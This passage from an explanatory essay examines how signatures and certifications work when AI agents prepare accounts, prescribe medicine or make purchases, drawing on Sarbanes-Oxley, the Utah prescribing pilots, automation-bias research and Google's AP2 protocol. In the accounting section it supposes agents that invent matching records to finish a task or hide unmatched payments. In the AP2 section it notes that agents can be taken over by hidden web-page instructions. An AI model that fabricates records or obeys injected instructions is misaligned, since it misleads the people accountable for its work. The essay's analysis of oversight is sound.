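Congress responded with clause 4, in which the executive certifies that she set up controls to make sure bad news reached her, so she can't truthfully sign if she has arranged not to hear it. Her ignorance is therefore no longer an excuse, and may be a sign that her statement about the controls is false. American criminal law also treats people as knowing a fact if they believe it is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it, though prosecutors have to prove the avoidance.

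The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, strengthened this answer in *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen* (2016). Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve had certified the accounts of Basin Water, a maker of water-treatment units that later had to restate its results for 2006 and 2007. They argued that the SEC's rule only punished officers who failed to file a certificate. The court disagreed because "one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant". Officers need a sufficient basis to believe that their certificate is accurate. The court did not decide whether Jensen and Tekulve had one, and sent the case back for a jury trial.

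How careless an officer must be to be liable is less settled. According to Mintz (2016), one judge in *Jensen* would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. Under that test, an executive who evaluated the controls honestly but poorly would not be liable.

*Jensen* also concerned section 304 of the act, which deals with the incentive more directly. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the two top officers must repay any bonus, share-based pay and profits from selling the company's shares that they received in the twelve months after the false report. The court held that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct, so an executive gains less from not knowing about it.

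The certificate's weak point is enforcement. Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg's *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions over false certificates from 2020 to 2024. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024 alone, it brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds. It had never brought a case solely because an officer was negligent in certifying, and it had apparently brought only one solely for a knowingly false certificate. Most of the officers it pursued ran small companies, and the false certificate was usually an extra charge in a fraud case.

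The paper calls this a deliberate policy choice. Another possible reason is that the SEC sees little point in proving a bad certificate if it can prove fraud. But the duty to evaluate controls matters most where nobody can prove fraud, so an executive who neglects it has had little to fear from the regulator.

### Whether signing makes people more careful

Signatures might improve conduct even without prosecutions, if people take more care over work that has their name on it. The best natural experiments come from auditing. A lead partner directs an audit firm's check of a company's accounts, but British audit reports used to carry only the firm's signature. For financial years starting from April 2008, the partner has had to sign in their own name.

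Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared UK audits before and after the signature requirement took effect. They also compared the UK companies with similar ones in the United States and other European countries, where the requirement had not changed at the same time. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* summarises two of the improvements they found. Companies became less likely to just meet or narrowly beat an earnings target. Abnormal accruals also fell. These are profits booked before any cash arrives, beyond what a company's business would normally explain, and they can be a sign of manipulated accounts. Audit fees rose significantly, which is consistent with partners doing more work, although they may also have charged more for the personal risk.

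The rule was introduced during the financial crisis, which gave auditors other reasons to be careful. The comparison with other countries helps separate the rule's effect from the crisis's, but the crisis hit some countries harder than others.

The United States took a milder approach in 2017. Rule 3211 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, requires the firm to name the lead partner on a separate form, but the partner doesn't have to sign the audit report. Opponents had argued that partners already faced enough internal and external checks, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024).

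Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared the change in audits under the new rule with the change in control groups that the rule did not affect. Any immediate effect on quality or fees appeared only for some measures, control groups or types of company. They said they were "unable to detect a significant change in audit quality" due to the rule, as CFO Dive reported. But Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found significantly higher quality and fees, and faster audits, in the same first year. If the effect were large, the choice of control group probably wouldn't matter so much. Chan Li worked on both the British study and *What's in a Name?*, so the difference between the British and American results is unlikely to come from researchers' prior opinions. Signing may do more than being named on a form, but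 the two countries differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Psychologists once seemed to have much stronger evidence. In a 2012 paper, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, 101 people were paid for each puzzle they said they had solved. The paper reported that 37% of those who signed first cheated, compared with 79% of those who signed last. In a field experiment covering 13,488 policies at an insurer, customers who signed first reported driving about 2,400 more miles per car (10%), even though higher mileage could raise their premiums. Government agencies began moving signature lines to the top of their forms.

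In 2020 the same five researchers and two others published six new experiments that found no effect. Five were variations on the original idea, with 4,559 participants in total. The sixth repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times as many as in the original. The following year, the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated data in the insurance experiment. The supposed mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around a typical distance. The journal retracted the original paper in September 2021.

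The failed replication shows that moving the signature line doesn't make people more honest. Its main comparison was between two groups who both signed, so it doesn't show that signing has no effect. Still, a company shouldn't expect an "I certify" box above its approval button to make developers read more code. The British partners whose audits seemed to improve had also put their reputations at stake in a public document.

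### Executive certificates for software

The US government adapted this kind of certificate for software in 2022, after several serious hacks. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to use software only from suppliers that attested that they developed it securely. A standard form followed in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed it.

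The signer attested that the company consistently followed certain practices, including protecting the systems on which it built the software, tracking where components came from and checking for vulnerabilities before each release. The signer did not claim that the software was secure. An executive who knew how the company worked could therefore sign truthfully without reading any code, whether people or agents had written it.

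OMB withdrew the software attestation requirement on 23 January 2026. In its memo, quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB criticized "unproven and burdensome" processes that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies now set their own requirements (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). They may still ask for the attestation form, but Morrison Foerster expects the change to create more uncertainty for suppliers (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

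"Unproven" is a fair criticism, since a signed list of practices doesn't show that attackers get in less often. "Burdensome" is more doubtful. Steve Lipner, head of the software-security industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his group had not found the form especially burdensome. The group's main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own security framework.

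The European Union is moving in the opposite direction. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with software in them, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. The manufacturer must draw up a declaration of conformity stating that the product meets the act's essential requirements, and a named person signs it on the manufacturer's behalf. The manufacturer takes sole responsibility for the declaration. For most products, it can do the assessment without an outside inspector.

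A European signer therefore makes a claim about the product, whereas the American signer described a process. One requirement is that the product has no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when it goes on sale. On its own, this would give manufacturers a reason not to look for vulnerabilities. As in Sarbanes-Oxley, a second duty partly corrects this, because manufacturers must also test their products regularly. A substantial modification requires a fresh assessment. If agents release fifty changes a day, somebody has to decide which are substantial, and the person who signed the declaration depends on that decision being right.

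### What an executive must know about a fleet of agents

Audit regulators have said little about what a signer must know when AI helps prepare or check accounts. At a November 2025 meeting of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, board members called for regulatory clarity on AI (King & Spalding, *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights*, 2025). A week later one of them, Christina Ho, said the regulator had fallen behind and audit firms needed guidance on validating AI models and documenting their use (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The PCAOB's newer rules on technology-assisted analysis don't specifically cover AI, according to CalCPA, the California accountants' society, so firms assume the older standards allow it if they validate the tools. In May 2026, auditors, investors and lawmakers were still pressing the board to act (Bloomberg Law, *Audit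 Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026).

Section 302 gives a fair idea of what an executive would need. Suppose the online shop has grown, sold shares to the public and assigned 300 agents to approve refunds, match payments to orders and decide which year each sale belongs in. Its chief executive needs a complete list of the agents that can change the accounts, showing what each may change and who can widen its permissions, but she doesn't have to know why an agent booked a particular order in December.

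She also needs evidence that bad news reaches her. If an agent can't match 3,000 payments to any order, it might report them to a person, or it might find a way to make them match. Someone needs to test the agent with deliberately mismatched payments and tell her the result.

Agents can also turn small errors into material ones. A clerk who misunderstands when to record a sale affects only the orders that clerk handles, perhaps one fortieth of the total if there are 40 clerks, but if all the agents run on the same model and make the same mistake, it may affect all 400,000 December orders. At $50 each, that would put $20 million of sales in the wrong year. Having a second agent approve the first one's entries formally separates their duties, but the second may well make the same mistake. The executive would have to know whether anything in the process, such as a person or a conventional program,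 works independently of the model.

The evaluation also goes out of date. Clause 6 requires the chief executive to report significant changes made after the evaluation, and an AI supplier that replaces the model in February may have changed how all of those controls work. She can't report that change unless the supplier tells the shop about it, so the contract has to require notice.

Clause 5 fits agents poorly. It requires the officers to disclose any fraud, however small, by managers or other employees with a significant role in the controls. An agent isn't an employee, so if one invents matching records to finish its task, the fraud requirement doesn't literally apply. The chief executive would probably still have to disclose the incident as a weakness in the controls, but only if the weakness was significant.

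The agents can't join the chain of sub-certifications either, because they can't be held accountable for what they sign. If 15 managers run 20 agents each, those managers have to certify the agents' work, and each needs enough time and access to test it. The chief executive can then rely on their findings when she signs. If the managers only forward the agents' own reports that all is well, their 15 signatures don't give her the sufficient basis that the court required in *Jensen*.

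## Doctors' approval of prescriptions written by AI

Some doctors in Utah are in a similar position to a manager who certifies the work of 20 agents and can test only some of it. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Every prescription carries a doctor's name, but the doctors check less as the pilot goes on.

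ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day. Becker's Hospital Review instead reports that this second stage ends at the 500th patient overall, so it would cover only 400. In the third stage, a doctor reviews a weekly sample.

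The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages differently. In the first stage, two independent Utah doctors must approve every prescription. A pilot can apply to move to weekly reviews after prescribing only once the AI has agreed with doctors in at least 95% of cases and missed no "hard stops", across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a fact, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that requires the AI to refuse or to hand the patient to a doctor. The final stage is a monthly sample of at least 10%. In both accounts, prior approval is followed by later review and then sampling, but the state's version seems to keep prior approval for longer.

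The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and can't prescribe tablets. A wrong choice is more likely to cause irritation than lasting harm, so acne is a sensible place to start.

### What the doctor's name certifies at each stage

| Stage | When a doctor looks at the case | What the name can truthfully state when the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
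|---|---|---|
| Approval first | Before the prescription goes out | The doctor examined this patient's record and judged the treatment suitable |
| Review afterwards | Within about a day or a week | The doctor authorised the system to prescribe, and will look at this case soon |
| Sample | For most patients, never | The doctor authorised the system to prescribe |

The name on the prescription looks the same in all three stages. Every prescription is issued under the licence of a doctor whom the state calls the "prescriber of record". For refills, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that a doctor approves each one "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Approval through a protocol is like the approval the lawyer in *Clomon* gave to a form letter without ever seeing the debtors' files. It certifies that the doctor authorised the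 prescription, and only in the first stage does the doctor's name also certify that the doctor checked it.

Even in the first stage, the doctor mostly sees the photographs of the face and answers to set questions that the AI has collected. If the AI recorded an answer wrongly, an unsuitable treatment may look suitable.

Federal law may be one reason to keep a doctor's name on prescriptions that no doctor has read. It generally requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner licensed by law, and a state can waive only its own rules. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the questions of whether an AI may prescribe at all and whether the tool is a medical device that needs federal clearance.

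### The earlier pilot for refills

Utah had already tried a similar scheme with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 drugs but can't change a dose or start a new treatment. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. They then check 5–10% each month. The company also promised to tell pharmacists which renewals came from an AI, which makes the doctor's name less misleading.

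In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The board argued that every refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a patient who keeps renewing a drug may stay on a poor treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It also complained that nobody had consulted it.

The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials refused to suspend the pilot, saying it was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a reasonable answer about the first stage, provided the reviews were careful, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the third stage, in which doctors don't reassess most refills.

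The early results were reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### Who answers for a patient outside the sample

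Suppose Maya joins the acne pilot in its third stage. She reports an allergy, the AI overlooks it, and the cream makes her face blister. Her case was not in the sample, so no doctor had seen it.

A patient who is harmed can sue Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with the company, makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Nolla's terms of use cannot exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The company must also carry insurance that covers errors by the AI, or insure itself. These terms apply whether or not a doctor sampled the patient's case.

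Nolla's contract words patients' rights a little more narrowly than the contract for Doctronic's earlier pilot. Doctronic's agreement waives no legal remedy for anyone its AI harms, whereas Nolla's preserves remedies for people who are "physically harmed", except as they relate to the relief the state has granted. The state maintains that patients keep all their usual remedies, so the difference may never matter, but a defence lawyer could use it to argue otherwise.

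The doctor's position is less clear. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures patients that licensed professionals are responsible for what the tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". The Doctronic agreement seems to conflict with that assurance, because in it the state's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient.

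A doctor who only lends their name to Doctronic's refills therefore has little to fear from the licensing division, although a patient can still sue. But the promise may not cover a doctor who reviews a refill and misses a mistake, because that doctor has arguably done more than lend their name. If it doesn't, the agreement protects that doctor less than one who never looked at the refill.

Maya would also find it hard to prove that her named doctor was negligent in her case, because the doctor made no decision about it. She would probably have to argue that a careful doctor would not have authorised the system, or would have checked a larger sample of its prescriptions.

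### What a clean run of cases proves

Suppose doctors check 100 prescriptions written by an AI and find no errors. The AI may still make some, because 100 correct prescriptions in a row could be luck. If it got 3% of prescriptions wrong, the chance of 100 correct in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%, and a higher error rate would make that chance even smaller. Statisticians would therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about 3%.

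Dividing three by the number of cases approximates the limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. (The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) After 500 clean cases, the limit is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%.

This assumes that the doctors notice every error. If an AI has a 6% error rate and they catch only half its errors, they will see errors in 3% of cases, so 100 cases with no errors noticed rule out only error rates above about 6%. In general, the limit is three divided by the product of the number of cases and the share of errors the checker catches.

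| Cases checked, no error found | Checker catches every error | Checker catches half | Checker catches one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

A second doctor helps if the two make different mistakes. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they catch three quarters, and the limit on the AI's error rate after 100 cases with no errors found is 4%. But if both would mistake the same rash for acne, neither the second doctor nor another thousand cases would help catch that error.

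Utah's benchmarks allow some disagreement between doctors and the AI. Agreement of 95% allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and if the AI was wrong in all five, its true error rate could be as high as about 10%. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. In a third pilot, for psychiatric refills, the company Legion must reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 cases and 99% on the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Some disagreements are harmless, since two good doctors may prefer different creams.

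If a pilot advances based on how often doctors agree with the AI, careless reviewers would move it to the next stage faster than careful ones, because a doctor who approves everything unread agrees 100% of the time. The company has an interest in reaching the next stage, and its chief medical adviser is on the team of doctors overseeing the pilot. The state also plans for outside auditors to test the AI's safeguards, which is valuable but doesn't show how many errors the doctors catch.

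### Rare errors and new models

The same low error rate can include errors of very different severity. Suppose an AI writes 10,000 prescriptions and makes mistakes in 100 of them, an error rate of 1%. All 100 mistakes might be creams that are slightly too strong, or 90 might be equally harmless while in the other ten the AI treats a skin cancer as a stubborn spot.

Sampling is poor at finding those ten dangerous prescriptions. If doctors check a random 10% of all prescriptions, they will see one of the ten on average, and there is a 35% chance they see none. If they also miss half of the errors in the prescriptions they check, the chance that they find none rises to 60%. To show that a dangerous error happens less than once in 10,000 prescriptions, they would need to check about 30,000 and find no dangerous errors, even if their checking were perfect.

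Hard stops have a similar problem. If one patient in 50 is pregnant, 500 cases test the AI's pregnancy check only ten times. Passing all ten is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

Doctronic's original target of 250 patients was especially weak because it covered so many drugs, with an average of little more than one case per drug. The AI could have reached the target by handling blood-pressure tablets perfectly, with hardly any prescriptions for blood thinners. The state later required 250 prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can move to the second stage. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Even so, in a group of 50 drugs, 250 prescriptions would average only five per drug.

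All these figures also hold only if the same AI wrote every prescription. If the company replaces its model after patient 500, the error-free record up to then is evidence only about the old model. The new one may well be better on average, but it can fail on cases that the old one handled correctly, so the count should start again. Some evidence may carry over if only a small part changes. For example, a fixed list of permitted creams still rules out tablets, whichever model chooses from it.

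Doctronic planned to train its AI further on patients' outcomes, so the system could change throughout the pilot. For the acne pilot, the state lists three events that return the service to full review by doctors (a critical system failure, a data breach and a severe adverse event), but a change of model is not among them.

### How often doctors catch a machine's errors

Since the late 1990s, radiologists have used software that marks suspicious areas on scans, so the earliest evidence on doctors comes from them. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues tested specialists on mammograms (breast X-rays), including some with cancers that the software had failed to mark. A similar group without the software recognised 46% of these cancers, but those using it recognised 21%, apparently because the missing marks reassured them.

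Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2023, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggested ratings wrong. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

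More experienced radiologists did better but still made errors. These percentages are not quite detection rates, because the radiologists would have got some ratings wrong even without advice, and a wrong rating doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues that used ChatGPT, the kind of AI that can write a prescription. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half received correct advice from ChatGPT on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%; after adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained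 them, the gap on those cases was about twice as large.

The trial was small, and no group worked without AI. The gap therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and we can't use it to calculate what share of the errors the doctors caught. But it suggests that a training course is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice, even when they have agreed to be careful and have time to think.

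Researchers in all three studies included far more errors than a working product should make. A doctor who reviews 500 acne prescriptions may see only a few errors, and people generally get worse at spotting things that rarely appear. But doctors treating real patients have more reason to concentrate. In the test where people reviewed a coding agent's commands, they caught fewer than 14% of the dangerous ones, but that was a different task. For acne prescriptions, a catch rate of half is a guess, and Utah could measure the actual rate by adding known mistakes to the doctors' queue.

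### Judging first and seeing the AI's answer afterwards

One possible remedy is to have the doctor decide before seeing the AI's decision. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

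*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, compared showing 70 US doctors an AI's opinion before or after they gave their own. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. Judging first therefore kept most of the AI's benefit. The trial did not plant errors in the AI's opinions, so it can't show whether judging first helps doctors catch more of them.

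There is better evidence that details of the display affect whether doctors catch an AI's errors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times. In three of the sessions the radiologists were also shown AI results, which were false for 12 of the X-rays. When the AI wrongly reported nothing suspicious, the radiologists missed the abnormality 33% of the time, compared with 2.7% without AI. In a version where the software drew a box around any area it found suspicious, they missed it 20.7% of the time. Only four of the X-rays were wrongly reported as clear, so the exact figures are uncertain.

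Bernstein and colleagues also varied whether the radiologists believed the AI's result would stay on file. When the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists followed it in 86% of cases if they thought the result would be kept and 80.5% if they thought it would not. Keeping records to hold reviewers to account may therefore encourage them to defer to the AI, because a doctor may find it safer to agree with a machine if a later investigator can see that they overruled it.

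For acne prescriptions, the doctor could easily judge each case before seeing the AI's choice, by looking at the photographs and the patient's answers and picking a treatment from the same short list. This would also make the state's 95% benchmark more meaningful, because agreement is much better evidence when neither the doctor nor the AI has seen the other's answer. In the third stage, the doctor could review the sample the same way, though that wouldn't help Maya.

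### When the checker loses practice

A doctor's approval of a prescription written by AI is useful only if the doctor could have found a mistake in it. Regular use of AI may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer.

In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight such growths. They compared only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

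The fall of six percentage points is large, but the study didn't randomise doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. His doubt is supported by the fact that doctors using AI also found growths in fewer patients than before (25.3%), although trials usually find that such tools raise detection. It would also be surprising if doctors with decades of practice lost so much skill in three months. They may instead have stopped searching as hard, which they could probably reverse.

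Reviewing prescriptions is a different job from operating the camera, so we can't assume the six points apply to acne. But if the AI handles most of the mild cases, new doctors may treat few of them before they are asked to judge its work. North Carolina addresses the same worry by requiring engineers to remain able to reproduce an AI's output without it.

The loss would be hard to see in the pilot's reports. Suppose the reviewers go from catching half of the AI's errors to catching a quarter over two years. After 500 apparently clean cases, the upper bound on the AI's error rate would rise from 1.2% to 2.4%, but the doctors would object less often, so their agreement with the AI would go up. Their medical licences would remain valid. The company could have each reviewer treat some patients without the AI every month, and could record how many planted errors each one caught in the past three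 months. A reviewer who caught four out of 20 could still sign, but the state would know how reliable that approval was.

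## Payments and contracts made by an agent

For more than 25 years, US contract law has let programs make binding contracts for the people who use them, even if nobody looked at the terms. This works because a supplier who receives an order for cardboard boxes mainly needs to know who will pay. By contrast, when a pharmacist sees a doctor's name on a prescription, they assume that a doctor considered the patient.

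### Contracts that nobody read

Suppose the online shop's stock program detects at 3 a.m. that boxes are running low and orders 400 from a supplier's program, which accepts. Both companies are bound by the order under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted this model statute. Section 14, as published in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, lets programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the programs' actions or the resulting terms.

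Section 9 links the order to the shop by attributing a signature or record to a person if it was that person's act. The supplier can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. In their comments, the drafters treat a program as its user's tool, so what the program does counts as the user's act. They also foresaw that AI might produce programs that act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

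Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which also applies in New York, a court likewise can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because programs formed it, as long as the programs' actions are "legally attributable" to the person to be bound.

These laws require only a statement of authority, which the shop gave in advance by setting up the program. Nobody certifies that 400 boxes is the right number. Ordinary contract law still applies, so the shop could get out of the contract if the supplier had lied about the boxes.

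Section 10 of the uniform act protects people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's program. If a customer types 11 instead of 1 and the website offers no chance to correct it, the customer can usually cancel by reporting the error promptly and returning the goods. But the section covers an error "made by the individual", so a customer whose own agent types 11 may not qualify.

The United Nations has since tried to write rules for less predictable software. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) covers systems that can act without a person's review, even if the same input can produce different outputs. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, each action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose.

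Under Article 8 of the model law, the other party can't rely on an action by the system if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the shop has bought 400 boxes a month for three years and its agent suddenly orders 40,000, the supplier should probably ask before shipping them. If the agent orders 600, the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake and the shop has to pay. This seems fair, because the shop bears its agent's ordinary mistakes but a supplier can't profit from an obvious one. The model law binds nobody until a legislature adopts it, and it is mainly meant for international trade.

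### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Article 8 depends on what the other party knew, which is hard to apply if the other party was also a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update part of its system, and most of the usual offers disappeared from the exchange. Quoine's software then forced some customers to buy the cryptocurrency ether at whatever price was available.

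When B2C2's program lacked market data, it used a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate. It sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

A contract can fail if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other knew about it. A program cannot have knowledge in the legal sense, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and the court found that he had not expected customers to accept it only by mistake. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. One of the five judges dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

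The majority's test suits a deterministic program, because its programmer chose the price that caused the dispute. An AI agent that negotiates in ordinary language may offer a price that nobody chose or foresaw. The programmer would then have no beliefs about that price for a court to find, and the company would keep the profit from the other side's mistake. The dissenting judge's question, like article 8's "should have known", can still be answered in such a case.

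### One purchase through Google's payment protocol

Contract law can bind a shopper to an agent's order, but the shop and the bank still want evidence that the shopper sent the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence through signed instructions called mandates. Google published AP2 in September 2025 and gave it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, in April 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, the first version had separate mandates for the shopper's request, the final basket and the payment.

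The current version of AP2, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the wallet provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor what the agent may spend. Each is "open" if it sets conditions for a future purchase, or "closed" if it approves a particular one.

Suppose Leo asks his agent for road-running shoes in size 9, under $120, delivered by Friday. If he stays at his phone, the purchase goes as follows:

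1. The agent finds a pair for $110, and the shop signs the finished basket.
2. The agent passes the basket to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software runs without any AI.
3. Leo sees the shoes and the total there and approves them with his fingerprint. The software then signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, which both contain the hash of the same basket.
4. The wallet provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches its basket, and takes the payment.
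5. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

If Leo wants the agent to buy while he sleeps, he has to sign before there is a basket to approve. The agent first tells Leo what it understands him to want, and he signs open mandates containing his conditions and the agent's public key. When the agent later finds a pair, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The shop and the wallet provider must check the closed mandates against Leo's conditions and refuse the purchase if any condition isn't met. A shop that isn't sure it can meet the request may also ask Leo to come back and confirm.

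AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the conditions that an open mandate can contain. They cover Leo's request only in part.

| What Leo wants | Condition he can sign | If the agent gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Size 9 | A list of acceptable item numbers | The shop must refuse any item not on the list |
| Under $120 | A maximum payment | The wallet provider must refuse a higher one |
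| Delivery by Friday | None in the standard list, which limits only the date of payment | A pair that arrives the following Wednesday passes every check |
| Suitable for roads | None, except through the choice of item numbers | Trail shoes on the list pass every check |

Developers can define new conditions, including one for delivery. But a shop must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed, so Leo's Friday deadline would block the purchase at every shop that hadn't adopted the delivery condition.

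If Leo receives a pair whose number wasn't on his list, he never authorised the purchase, and the records show that the shop should have refused the order. If the shoes are on the list but arrive on Wednesday, the agent has ignored his deadline, but he still authorised the purchase because nothing he signed mentions a deadline.

The list can also be wrong, because the agent writes it. Each entry has a number and a title, but the shop compares only the numbers. Suppose the agent puts the number for a women's 9 next to the title "Road shoe, blue, size 9". Leo reads the title and approves, and he receives a pair about a size and a half too small, even though all the signatures are valid. The title in the record at least helps him show what he thought he was buying.

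The documentation overstates what a signed mandate proves by calling it "non-repudiable proof of intent". The specification makes a more modest claim in its discussion of disputes, where the mandates are evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) makes a similar point in its headline, adding that the protocol is "no help" when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. "No help" is about right for the Wednesday delivery but too harsh for the $120 limit, which a wallet provider can enforce.

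A further weakness is that, in one of AP2's two arrangements, the company that provides the agent signs the mandates with its own key after Leo approves them on its screen. The signature shows only that the company reported his consent. If Leo later blames the agent, the evidence that he consented comes from the company he is arguing with. The protocol forbids the company to let the agent access that key, but a bank has to trust the company to comply.

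### What the signers at Bybit saw

AP2 has a trusted surface because its designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions on a web page from taking over an agent, so they treat the agent itself as a possible attacker. A theft in February 2025 showed what can happen when the screen can't be trusted either.

Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, kept some customer funds in an account that needed several authorised people to approve each transfer. On 21 February, those people approved what their screens showed as a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. Thieves had tampered with the software that displayed it, and the transaction the signers signed gave the thieves control of the account. They took about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

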